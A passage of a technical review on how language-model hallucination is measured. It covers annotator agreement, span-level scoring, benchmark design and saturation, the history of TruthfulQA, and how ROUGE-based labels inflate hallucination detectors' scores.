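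The definition was missing far less often than in the audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, probably because it is hard to ask people to find hallucinations without telling them what to look for.

Schmidtová and colleagues rated annotator agreement as high in 20 of the evaluations that reported a score, medium in 15 and low in 2. They suspect that some authors hide low scores because reviewers might hold them against the paper, and they urge reviewers not to treat low agreement as an easy reason to reject. If they are right, publication pressure makes human labels look more reliable than they are. Low scores could also be rare for a better reason, which is that researchers revise their guidelines until the annotators agree.

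To improve reporting, the ACL's reviewing system has since 2022 required authors to complete a checklist that includes the annotators' guidelines and pay. Of the 47 surveyed papers subject to the checklist, 14 still provided no guidelines and 31 didn't report pay. Guidelines were available for 9 of the 17 evaluations from ACL, one of the field's most prestigious conferences, and for 7 of the 8 from INLG, a smaller specialist conference that didn't require the checklist. These samples are too small to rank the conferences, but they suggest that requiring natural errors and human labels, as in the experiment imagined earlier, would achieve little unless reviewers enforced the rule.

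Human judges also checked mostly for faithfulness errors, and much less for the factuality errors that most short-question benchmarks test. Of the 64 evaluations, 31 covered summarization and only 6 covered question answering. Only 7 papers had people check the output against knowledge from outside the source.

The number of hallucination papers that mention human evaluation has kept growing, but their share of all hallucination papers has fallen sharply. Schmidtová and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Authors have little incentive to do human evaluation when so many others don't, and many may consider standard benchmark scores enough. Model judges are also a cheaper substitute, and the number of hallucination papers using them rose from 1 in 2023 to 40 in 2024. The first reason is close to the incentive explanation and the last is about cost, but their data can't separate the two.

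### How the unit of measurement changes a score

Even careful studies can produce scores that are not comparable. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, describe detection benchmarks by where the errors come from, which types of error the labels distinguish, and how much text each label covers.

One way to classify hallucination benchmarks is by how their errors arise. In natural benchmarks, a model makes the errors while doing a task normally, and someone finds them afterwards. RAGTruth, which tests systems that answer from supplied documents, is an example. In semi-natural benchmarks, the builders make errors more likely but don't write them. PsiloQA withholds the text that the model needs, and HaluEval-Wild uses real users' queries that were chosen because they were likely to cause errors. Synthetic benchmarks contain errors or misleading source texts that the builders created. HADES,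 for instance, consists of text in which the builders replaced some of the words.

Some benchmarks, such as HaluEval, label only whether a hallucination is present, while others use long lists of error types. RAGTruth's labels separate conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and obvious cases from subtle ones. TofuEval, which covers summaries of dialogues, and DiaHalu, which covers conversations over several turns, have a category for faulty reasoning. Labels for the seriousness of an error are much rarer. WikiBio-GPT3 distinguishes minor from major inaccuracies, HILT has three levels of severity, and FaithBench's annotators could mark a hallucination as benign. People who rely on a model presumably care more about how serious an error is than about whether it involves an entity or a relation, so the critics have a point. But seriousness is hard to label without knowing what the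 reader will do with the answer, and it would be hard whatever the rewards for publishing.

A label can cover a whole answer, a span of text within it or a single factual claim, and some benchmarks combine these. Belikova and Rykov express the effect of all these choices in a formula. Slightly simplified, the score of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B* is

S(d; B) = average over the items in B of μ(Π(d(x)), ℓ).

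Here *x* is an item with a prompt, an answer and any evidence, and *ℓ* is its label. The function Π converts the detector's output into the form the benchmark needs, and μ is the scoring rule. If a detector flags individual words but the benchmark labels whole answers, Π might count an answer as hallucinated when the detector flags a single word, or only when it flags several. This choice changes the score even though the detector is the same.

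In one illustration, Belikova and Rykov score the same prediction against character, word, entity and sentence labels, using a measure suited to each. The scores range from 0.27 to 1.00. This is only one prediction, so it doesn't show how often scores differ this much. The measure also changes with the unit, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the difference.

A simpler invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose a model writes that the Eiffel Tower opened to the public in March 1887, when it really opened in May 1889. The annotator marks "March 1887" as the error, but the detector marks only "1887". A common measure here is F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of what the detector marked that is really wrong, with recall *R*, the share of the error that it found:

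F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Everything the detector marked is wrong, so its precision is 1. It found 4 of the 10 erroneous characters, counting the space, for an F1 of 0.57. If the score counts words instead, it found one of two, for an F1 of 0.67. It scores 1.00 if the benchmark labels whole sentences, because it picked the right sentence, and zero if the marked text must match the labeled boundaries exactly.

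Belikova and Rykov also tested the problem on real annotations from the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual benchmark in which several people marked the errors in each answer. They treated one annotator as a detector and scored that person's markings against the others'. The average character-level F1 was 0.65 when the reference was the text that most of the others had marked, and 0.57 when it was all the text that any of them had marked. The score for exact boundaries fell from 0.29 to 0.07 with the same change.

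This is better evidence than the single illustration because it comes from 154 answers and actual disagreements between people. If a typical annotator gets only 0.65, a detector with the same score may be about as good as a person at marking where errors begin and end.

Belikova and Rykov propose a measure that gives full credit for marking part of a larger error. On the same annotations, it moves in the opposite direction, rising from 0.41 to 0.75 when the reference gets broader. But a detector that marks just one character inside each error gets a perfect score, so they recommend reporting the measure alongside a measure of overlap.

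### Seven properties of a good detection benchmark

In a paper for ACL 2026, Chen and colleagues listed seven properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have. It should contain natural hallucinations, test labels checked by people, and tasks with long source documents. It should cover both output that contradicts the source and output that can't be verified from it. The answers should come from several models and several subject areas. The training labels should include realistic mistakes, because developers often have to train detectors on imperfect labels.

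None of the 23 existing benchmarks that Chen and colleagues examined had all seven properties, though TRIVIA+, which they built, does. This result depends heavily on the last property, realistic mistakes in training labels, which none of the 23 fully had. According to their comparison, RAGTruth and one part of Dolly have the other six. Realistic label mistakes are useful to people who train detectors, but a benchmark can measure detectors well without them. The list, which Chen and colleagues say may not be exhaustive, doesn't cover how serious the errors are or whether they resemble the ones users encounter.

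The case for natural errors and long documents is stronger, because Chen and colleagues tested detectors on both. A detector they trained on each benchmark's own labels reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval's artificial errors, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, such as the share of answers that are hallucinated, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of artificial errors. Within TRIVIA+, every detector's F1 was lower for source documents over 5,000 characters than for those under 1,000, by 0.09 to 0.23. Documents average about 9,300 characters in TRIVIA+ and about 1,300 in RAGTruth's question-answering part.

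The making of TRIVIA+ also shows why such benchmarks are rare. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds, but each was still right only about 77% of the time. They then collected up to six judgements per sentence. Even though they were trying to build a better benchmark, they relied on ROUGE, a word-overlap score, to avoid paying for judgements of correct answers. They used it to pick questions on which one model's answer shared almost no wording with the reference. When they checked whether this had skewed the results, detectors' AUROC differed by no more than 0.05 between answers with more and less overlap.

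Labelling with a model judge would have saved the researchers much more, but it would also have inflated one detector's score. That detector got an F1 of 0.93 against a model judge's labels, compared with 0.69 against the human labels. It was itself a prompted language model, so it probably made many of the same mistakes as the judge.

### Twelve benchmarks compared

The table lists twelve benchmarks discussed in both Chen and colleagues' study and Belikova and Rykov's, chosen to cover a range of tasks and labelling methods. Except for HaluEval and TRIVIA+, the entries rely on those two studies rather than the benchmarks' own papers. The table omits language because neither study records it systematically.

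| Benchmark | Task | Subject | Source of the errors | Who labelled them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | Free-form text | Unclear | Builders had words replaced | People |
| HaluEval | Questions, dialogue, summaries, general queries | Several | Mostly written by ChatGPT on request | Mostly known from the instructions; people for general queries |
| DelucionQA | Questions about a manual | Cars | Natural | People |
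| RAGTruth | Answers from supplied documents | Several | Natural | People |
| TofuEval | Summaries of dialogues | Unclear | Natural | People |
| FAVA-Bench | Open-ended answers | Several | Disputed | People |
| DiaHalu | Conversations over several turns | Several | Natural | People |
| ERBench | Factual questions | Several | Natural | A program |
| HaluEval-Wild | Real users' queries | Several | Natural, from queries likely to cause errors | A model judge |
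| Mu-SHROOM | Questions in several languages | Several | Natural | People |
| FaithEval | Questions with altered source texts | Several | Builders changed the source | People |
| TRIVIA+ | Questions with long documents | Web searches, medicine, Wikipedia and others | Natural, from questions likely to cause errors | People |

Because its entries were selected for variety, the table can't show how common each design is. A benchmark used by hundreds of groups counts the same as one that nobody uses. The table also can't show whether the builders chose a design for its cost, for experimental control or to please reviewers.

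Studies can disagree about whether a benchmark's errors are natural. Chen and colleagues count the errors in FAVA-Bench as natural, while Belikova and Rykov say that its builders inserted them. Chen and colleagues also count the errors in HaluEval-Wild as natural, because nobody told the models to make them. Belikova and Rykov class those errors as semi-natural, because the builders chose the queries to provoke them. Any count of how many benchmarks use natural errors will depend partly on such decisions.

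## Which benchmarks are cited, reused and outlived

Some benchmarks are far more popular than others. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for what the more popular ones have in common. They collected 31 benchmarks on three safety problems of language models, all of which appeared between 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT came out, and 1 November 2024. Of these, 13 are about hallucination, 12 are about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and 6 are about prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model will read). For comparison, they gathered 382 papers on the same problems that did not introduce a benchmark.

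### Working code and well-known authors

Chu and colleagues first checked whether the code worked. Two doctoral researchers separately followed each benchmark's instructions and gave up if they couldn't get the example scripts to run within four hours. When their results differed, the better one counted. The scripts ran for seven of the 13 hallucination benchmarks (54%), including five (38%) whose scripts ran without changes. Two others had scripts that didn't run, three had only data or other material, and one had no public repository. Across all 31 benchmarks, the scripts ran for 68% and ran without changes for 39%.

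A repository with a missing script can still be useful, because someone testing a new detector may need only the questions and labels and can write the rest. Broken scripts are more of a problem, because each group that repairs them may do it differently. A new version of OpenAI's software library broke many older programs, and 6 of the 27 public repositories had problems with it. One tester rewrote the affected code for the new version, while the other added a layer that translated between the old code and the new library. Both got the scripts to run, but two research groups that made these different repairs could report scores on the same benchmark after running different code.

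To measure adoption, Chu and colleagues counted each paper's citations per day since its release, excluding self-citations. Across the 31 benchmarks, this rate rose with the h-index of the best-known author. (An author has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) The rank correlation was 0.71, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. Papers with working code also had more citations per day than those with no accessible code. Measures of coding standards, such as how easy the code would be to maintain, had no significant relationship with citations.

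The finding about working code applies only to the comparison with papers that offered no code. Chu and colleagues could not show that working code attracts more citations than broken code, and only three of the benchmarks had scripts that failed to run. Authors who publish working code may also be more careful in other ways.

Fame attracts readers, which may explain the correlation with the h-index, but experienced researchers may also build better benchmarks. Chu and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations. If fame is the main reason, an unknown group has less to gain from careful design, because few people will notice it. That would make quick designs more attractive to groups without a famous author, but it would not explain why a famous author would choose one.

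These findings come from a small number of papers. If the 31 benchmarks are treated as a sample of all safety benchmarks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.85. The 13 hallucination benchmarks are too few to analyse alone, so the papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection may account for more of the pattern. The November 2024 cut-off also excludes two years of later work. Of the 30 benchmarks with known dates, 19 came out that year, so their citation rates reflect early attention more than lasting use.

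In one comparison, benchmark papers averaged 30.6 citations and other papers averaged 47.8. On hallucination, the benchmark papers' averages were below 60% of the other papers' on most measures of influence. A few very popular papers can pull an average up, however, and Chu and colleagues found no significant difference in citations when they compared the whole distributions for the three topics together. So benchmark papers in this period probably had no large citation advantage. This fits poorly with the idea that researchers build benchmarks because they are an easy way to collect citations, though benchmark papers could still have been worth writing if they took less work.

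Chu and colleagues blame the poor state of the code on academic incentives. Reviewers mostly ignore code and citation counts mostly don't reflect it, so a benchmark's makers gain little by fixing it. The people who lose hours to debugging are often early in their careers and can't change these incentives. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it, and they also mention short grants and fast-changing software. In their survey of 42 researchers, 20 said better code made them more willing to cite a paper and 14 said it made no difference.

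### Citations are not uses

A paper can cite a benchmark without running it. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues picked 20 benchmark datasets at random and read 365 of the papers that cited them. Only a small fraction reported a result on the benchmark, and only 14 set a new record. Those that reported no result presumably cited it as background or related work, or to criticise it. So the correlation of 0.71 might mean that people mention well-known authors' work more often, without using it more.

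A better measure of use is the number of papers that report a score. Ott and colleagues used Papers With Code, a website that matched papers to datasets and results, to count these papers for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language research. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more different points in time, so many never found lasting use. Among language datasets, the most popular 10% appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. However, the website had only about a third of all record-setting results, so some benchmarks that look abandoned probably had users it missed.

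They also compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones, all with first results in 2018. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, a public ranking of models by score, but none of the unpopular ones did. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author at a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. The samples are small, but this resembles what Chu and colleagues found with different papers and a different measure of prominence. Popular datasets also tended to cover more kinds of task, which suggests that usefulness matters too.

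Dataset use seems to have become more concentrated in the years before chatbots. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measures this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers working on a task use all its datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if five datasets appear in 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 papers, the coefficient is about 0.63 after a correction for small samples. The median across machine learning tasks reached 0.60 by 2020, and Koch and colleagues estimated a rise of 0.11 since 2015.

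That trend only weakly supports the charge against hallucination benchmarks. Koch and colleagues found that it was weaker in language research, where even its direction depended on how they set up their statistical model. Their data also end two years before ChatGPT. They also found that in most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets built for a different task, which may be more relevant. HaluEval's reuse of older questions and articles is therefore normal practice in machine learning.

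Koch and colleagues also describe advantages of sharing benchmarks. A rich institution can pay for the labels once, and poorer groups can then use them for free. A single agreed score makes it easy to see which method did better, without waiting for reviewers to decide. But sharing also gives researchers a reason to choose a benchmark because reviewers will recognise it, even if another would suit the problem better. Criticism of this kind can also be rewarded, as the paper won a best paper award in the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS 2021, according to AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022).

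*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026. Only 7 are in its "Popular" tier, for benchmarks that have become community standards or have many citations. It lists 137 of the code repositories as stale, presumably because nobody has updated them for some time. This may do little harm, since a fixed list of questions needs few updates and changing it would make new scores impossible to compare with old ones. But without maintenance, wrong labels stay wrong and scripts stop working as the software around them changes.

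Solanke's catalogue also complicates the argument about peer review. Of the benchmarks whose place of publication is known, about 36% exist only as preprints, which are papers posted online without peer review. One of these, a jailbreak benchmark called AdvBench, has more than 2,600 citations. A benchmark can therefore bring its makers wide recognition without passing peer review. If that is common, the desire for citations may shape benchmarks more than the desire for acceptance does, and conference submission rules would have less effect.

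### How to tell when a benchmark is saturated

Even a popular benchmark can become saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to measure saturation and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. Most of the candidate benchmarks came from 61 reports that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published about their models. The 60 include two tests of short factual answers, TruthfulQA and SimpleQA, and one test of faithfulness to a document, FACTS Grounding.

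Their index compares the best score on a benchmark with the fifth best. Call these *s*₁ and *s*₅, written as shares of 1, and call the number of questions *n*. The first step is to estimate how far apart two such scores might be by luck, which is the standard error of the gap:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α].

The number α controls how much the size of the test matters, and its default value is 0.5. The second step is to divide the actual gap by the standard error:

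R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Finally, the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²).

If the gap is tiny compared with the standard error, R is close to 0 and the index is close to 1. A large gap gives an index near 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

If the best model on an 817-question benchmark scores 0.95 and the fifth-best scores 0.93, the gap is 0.02 regardless of α, but the index depends heavily on α.

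| Value of α | Questions count as | Standard error | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.336 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 (default) | about 29 | 0.063 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 817 | 0.012 | 1.70 | 0.05 |

At the default setting, which counts its 817 questions as 29, the benchmark is very highly saturated. If every question counts fully, as in an ordinary significance test, its saturation index is low. Akhtar and colleagues chose the default because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to hundreds of thousands, and the largest would otherwise dominate the results. This is a practical compromise that statistical theory doesn't require.

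The bottom row also shows that a benchmark can have a low index without reliably separating the top models. The gap in that row is only 1.70 standard errors, while an ordinary test at the 95% level requires at least 1.96, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. Many benchmarks with a "low" or "moderate" index would therefore fail that test if it used the same standard errors as the index.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The exact count deserves little weight because it depends on α. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, though most of the others moved by just one category. Their ranking was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two settings. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks by saturation than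 for counting how many are saturated.

The index also doesn't measure whether models have mastered a task. The definition of saturation requires the top models to be both hard to tell apart and close to the benchmark's ceiling, but the formula uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. These models might later improve a lot on the same questions.

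Akhtar and colleagues then used a statistical model to test several benchmark properties together, and found that age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. The trend with age is weak on its own, since the average index was 0.51 for benchmarks less than two years old and 0.60 for those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

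The result for size is partly built into the formula. If the invented benchmark had ten times as many questions and the same two scores, its index would fall from 0.90 to 0.73 without any change in the models. That is fair in one way, because a longer test can detect smaller differences, but it means the association is not independent evidence of how benchmarks age.

Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated than others, but they were also older. Adjusted for age, the correlation between citations and saturation was 0.22, which was not statistically significant. With only 60 benchmarks, this doesn't rule out a modest effect, but it suggests that popularity, as measured by citations, is not the main cause of saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference either, though only four of the benchmarks had secret questions.

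Another of their counts is more useful because it gives good evidence that benchmarks often stay in use after their faults are documented. They chose benchmarks that people still used to evaluate language models, and 40 of the 60 had documented problems such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or test data that had leaked into training text. This doesn't show that people were wrong to keep using them, since the problems range from a few bad questions to serious leaks. The 40 were also older on average than the other 20, at 51.5 months compared with 30.9, so critics had had more time to find their faults.

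### The life of TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA appeared in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and is one of the best-known tests of whether models make false statements. It is a useful case because it was carefully made, has well-known faults and is still in use.

Lin and colleagues studied how often models repeat common misconceptions. They distinguished two causes of false answers. A model may not have learned enough, as when GPT-3 got a multiplication wrong, and a larger model should then do better. Or it may repeat a popular mistake it learned from its training text, which they called an imitative falsehood. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 replied that you would have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but useless answer about what mirrors are.

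Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 TruthfulQA questions themselves, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies. The questions have a median length of nine words, and each comes with true and false reference answers and a source. The team first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3 and threw out those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380, which they didn't test on the model.

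An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to every question would therefore get a perfect score for truthfulness, so Lin and colleagues also recorded whether each answer was informative. The best version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a person with internet access, 94% of answers were truthful and 87% were both. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size.

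Lin and colleagues did more than most benchmark builders to check construct validity. To test whether confusing wording caused the errors, they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on these similarly worded questions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. These checks are good evidence that many of the errors came from popular misconceptions, although Lin and colleagues admit that some questions may exploit other weaknesses.

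People judged the answers in the main results, but this was expensive, so Lin and colleagues also offered two cheaper options. The first was a version of GPT-3 that they trained on human labels to judge answers. Its judgments matched people's on 90–96% of answers from models that weren't in its training data. The second was a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, because a program computes the probability that the tested model assigns to each reference answer.

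Other groups adopted the benchmark almost immediately, and by the time Lin and colleagues revised their paper, researchers had tested new models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI on it. In 2023 Hugging Face added the multiple-choice version to its Open LLM Leaderboard, a widely read ranking of publicly downloadable models. The company replaced all the leaderboard's tests with harder ones in June 2024. The version used on the most models was therefore the one that took the least work to score, as the critics would expect. But the leaderboard was meant to test thousands of models, and people could not have judged all those answers whatever the rewards for publishing.

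Lin and colleagues disclosed some of TruthfulQA's limits when they released it. An outside researcher who checked 100 questions disagreed with 7% of the reference answers, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of another person's answers as false. They suspected that some of these discrepancies were mistakes by the two people. They also warned that the questions didn't come from a deployed system, didn't test long answers and might overstate or understate how truthful a model is in use. Later, Bang and colleagues reported errors in the benchmark and called it saturated.

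TruthfulQA's saturation index is less conclusive, at a moderate 0.55. Akhtar and colleagues write that the spread among the top five models exceeds the uncertainty, but in their own figures the spread is 6.7 percentage points and the standard error is 8.6. If all 817 questions counted fully, the standard error would be only about 1.6 points and the index practically zero, so an ordinary significance test would easily distinguish the first model from the fifth. Their figures imply that these two models scored about 91% and 84%. If even a few per cent of the reference answers are wrong, there isn't much room left above 91%. TruthfulQA may therefore be close to its ceiling and still separate some of the models that score below it.

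TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, but people often treat it as a test of hallucination in general. A model that invents a date for Adam Kalai's birthday isn't repeating a popular misconception. Training a model to reject superstitions and conspiracy theories might raise its TruthfulQA score a lot without making it any less likely to invent dates. Lin and colleagues said that a good score would not show that a model is equally truthful on other tasks, so later users are mostly responsible for the broader use.

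### Why researchers still test detectors on it

Researchers also use TruthfulQA to test hallucination detectors. They label a model's answers to the 817 questions using the benchmark's reference answers, then test detectors on the labeled answers. Saturation among the best models matters less for this use, because detectors that use internal states often run on small open models that still make many mistakes.

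Higher scores eventually cause a problem for detector tests as well, because they leave fewer false answers to detect. A model that gets 58% of the questions right, as GPT-3 did at its best, gives 343 false answers. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.75 on these data, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.035. With a model that gets 90% right, there are only 82 false answers and the margin grows to about ±0.06. Two detectors' scores would then have to differ considerably before one could be confident that the better score wasn't luck.

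Researchers may have kept using TruthfulQA out of inertia, to compare new results with old ones, or because it is a good benchmark. It is hard to tell these reasons apart using citation counts, because all three produce the same citations.

One good reason to choose TruthfulQA is that it tests popular misconceptions, which some detectors have difficulty catching. Detectors that look for disagreement among repeated answers could catch an invented birthday, but a model that has learned that breaking a mirror brings bad luck may give the same false answer every time. Researchers who chose TruthfulQA to see whether a detector catches both kinds of error would presumably report it beside tests of other errors and explain why the results differ. Merit is a weaker explanation for the choice when a paper gives only an average over several benchmarks, and weaker still when the detector relies on cues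 in the wording of the answers, a fault that later tests have examined.

Most researchers would probably say they use TruthfulQA to compare their results with earlier work, since many older detectors already have scores on it. But those scores may not be comparable. One paper may use free answers and another the multiple-choice version, and researchers have had to use different judges since OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models behind the original one in January 2024. A careful team would rerun all the older detectors under the same conditions. It could do that on a newer benchmark too, so TruthfulQA's long record of earlier scores is no longer much of an advantage.

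Publication rewards could influence which benchmarks a team reports. Koch and colleagues point out that results on a familiar benchmark make a paper look more legitimate. A team that has rerun everything might still include TruthfulQA because reviewers would ask about it if it were missing. From the outside, this motive looks the same as a sincere wish for comparability. Inertia looks much the same too, because copying the list of benchmarks from an earlier paper also produces results that seem comparable.

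Companies have shown that replacing a benchmark is possible. SimpleQA and Vectara's hallucination leaderboard have both had revised versions. SimpleQA also provides a rough test of why researchers stay with TruthfulQA. It came out in late 2024 with five times as many questions as TruthfulQA and reference answers that make it just as easy to score. If detector researchers soon moved to it, they probably cared about size and easy scoring. If they kept TruthfulQA and added SimpleQA, they may have wanted to cover both misconceptions and obscure facts. The best evidence of inertia would be papers that used only TruthfulQA for years afterwards and gave no reason except that others had done so. A review of detector papers from 2025 and 2026 could check this by recording which benchmarks they used, what reasons they gave and whether they reran older detectors.

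## Re-tests that change how answers are scored

Researchers need to know which answers are hallucinations to test a hallucination detector, and most use a program to label them. If the program's mistakes happen to favor a detector, the detector's AUROC rises even though it is no better at finding hallucinations. Several groups have measured this effect by changing only the labels and keeping the questions, models and detectors the same.

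### How 0.3 became a convenient threshold

Detectors that use internal states or repeated answers need a model that the researchers can run themselves, so most teams generate new answers and then have to label them. For *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had two models answer 11,602 questions under two sets of instructions, producing about 46,000 answers. Labeling them at one minute each would take one person more than 770 hours. *UHGEval* (2023), a benchmark for Chinese language models, says that judging so many answers amounts to annotating a new dataset and is prohibitively expensive.

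The cheap alternative is to have a program compare each answer with a reference answer. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If this series has *L* words, the answer has *m* and the reference has *n*, the usual form of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

AUROC requires a yes-or-no label for each answer, so researchers pick a score threshold, often 0.3, and count every answer that scores at or below it as a hallucination.

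Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer is "Canberra". A model replies, "The capital of Australia is Canberra, although many people think it is Sydney." The reply is correct, but it has 13 words and shares only one with the reference, so it scores 2/14, or 0.14, and counts as a hallucination. The shorter reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" also fails, with a score of 0.29. When the reference is a single word, any answer longer than five words fails.

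Short wrong answers can pass as correct. In an example from Janiak and colleagues, a model answered that a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had "23 episodes" when the reference answer was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the answer scores 0.5.

The threshold was reasonable in one of the papers that first used it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, were testing a new detector called semantic entropy. It samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups:

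SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c),

where *p(c)* is the total probability of the answers with meaning *c*. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Ordinary entropy treats these as three different answers and comes to 0.94. Semantic entropy combines the first two and comes to 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is.

Kuhn and colleagues chose question answering partly because they could establish the right answers "without expensive human evaluation". They still checked 200 answers by hand on each of two datasets. Scoring with a threshold of 0.3 matched their own judgement on 96% of answers for TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 89% for CoQA, where the reference answers are sometimes longer. On TriviaQA, raising the threshold to 0.5 increased semantic entropy's AUROC only from 0.828 to 0.835.

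The model in that study was not a chatbot, and its instructions for TriviaQA included ten examples of short answers. Chatbots tend to reply in sentences. Members of the same group tested sentence-length answers a year later in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), and found that the overlap with a short reference was always too small. They therefore had GPT-4 compare each answer with the reference, and kept an overlap rule only for short phrases. Ji and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that traditional scores such as ROUGE match human judgements of hallucination poorly in several tasks.

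### Six detectors under two sets of labels

Janiak and colleagues tested how the 0.3 rule affects detectors' scores. They ran two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on questions from NQ-Open (real Google queries), TriviaQA, and SQuAD (which has longer questions). They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

They compared six detectors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Length-normalised entropy and semantic entropy use the spread of ten sampled answers, and Eigenscore, LogDet and eRank analyse the model's internal states. The table shows each detector's AUROC, averaged over the three question sets, when the instructions contained no example answers. The last row shows the AUROC from answer length alone, with longer answers counted as more suspicious.

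| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
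| Answer length alone | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

The largest fall was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower figure. Measured from the starting score, the fall is 31.5%. Neither percentage accounts for guessing, which already scores 0.5. Perplexity's apparent advantage over guessing fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

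Under the judge's labels, length-normalised entropy improved for Llama on all three question sets. Semantic entropy dropped much less than most of the others and had the highest average for both models. Under ROUGE labels it came third for Llama and second for Mistral, so a paper that used only ROUGE would have recommended a different detector.

The bottom row shows that counting words beat all six detectors for both models under ROUGE labels. This is partly an artefact, because the ROUGE threshold penalises long answers. But when the judge supplied the labels, length still beat four of the six detectors with Mistral and three with Llama. When the instructions included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers scored 0.713 with Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732.

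Janiak and colleagues isolated the effect of length by repeating sentences within Mistral's answers, which made them longer without adding information. On NQ-Open, four repetitions raised a detector's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964. They don't name the detector, though the starting AUROC matches perplexity's.

### The human check and its limits

A model judge also makes mistakes, so Janiak and colleagues had three people label each of 200 answers Mistral gave on NQ-Open. The published rates imply that people counted 70 of these as hallucinations. ROUGE and the judge each caught 67 of the 70, but ROUGE also flagged 100 answers that people considered correct, while the judge flagged 24. ROUGE therefore agreed with people on 97 of the 200 answers, slightly fewer than the 100 expected from coin tosses, and the judge agreed on 173.

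The researchers deliberately picked answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these figures don't show how often ROUGE is wrong in general. In the full data, the problem still seems large for Mistral. When Mistral was given no example answers, ROUGE counted 7.8% of its NQ-Open answers as correct, while the judge counted 39.0%. When Llama was given examples, the two scores were close, at 28.1% and 29.2%.

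The examples probably helped by showing the models how short an answer should be. With the examples, Llama's average AUROC for perplexity was practically the same under both sets of labels, and its average for semantic entropy was higher under the judge's labels. The word "illusion" in the title therefore fits the Mistral results much better than the Llama results. The 0.3 rule distorts the results most when a model gives long answers despite being asked for brief ones.

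The judge also labels refusals as hallucinations, so its labels don't distinguish abstaining from stating something false. This can't explain much of perplexity's fall, since Mistral refused only 72 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions in that test. It matters more for Llama, which refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when it had examples to follow. Those refusals made up more than a quarter of its "hallucinations" on SQuAD, and a detector that gave them low suspicion scores would have been penalized.

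### A wider comparison of scoring methods

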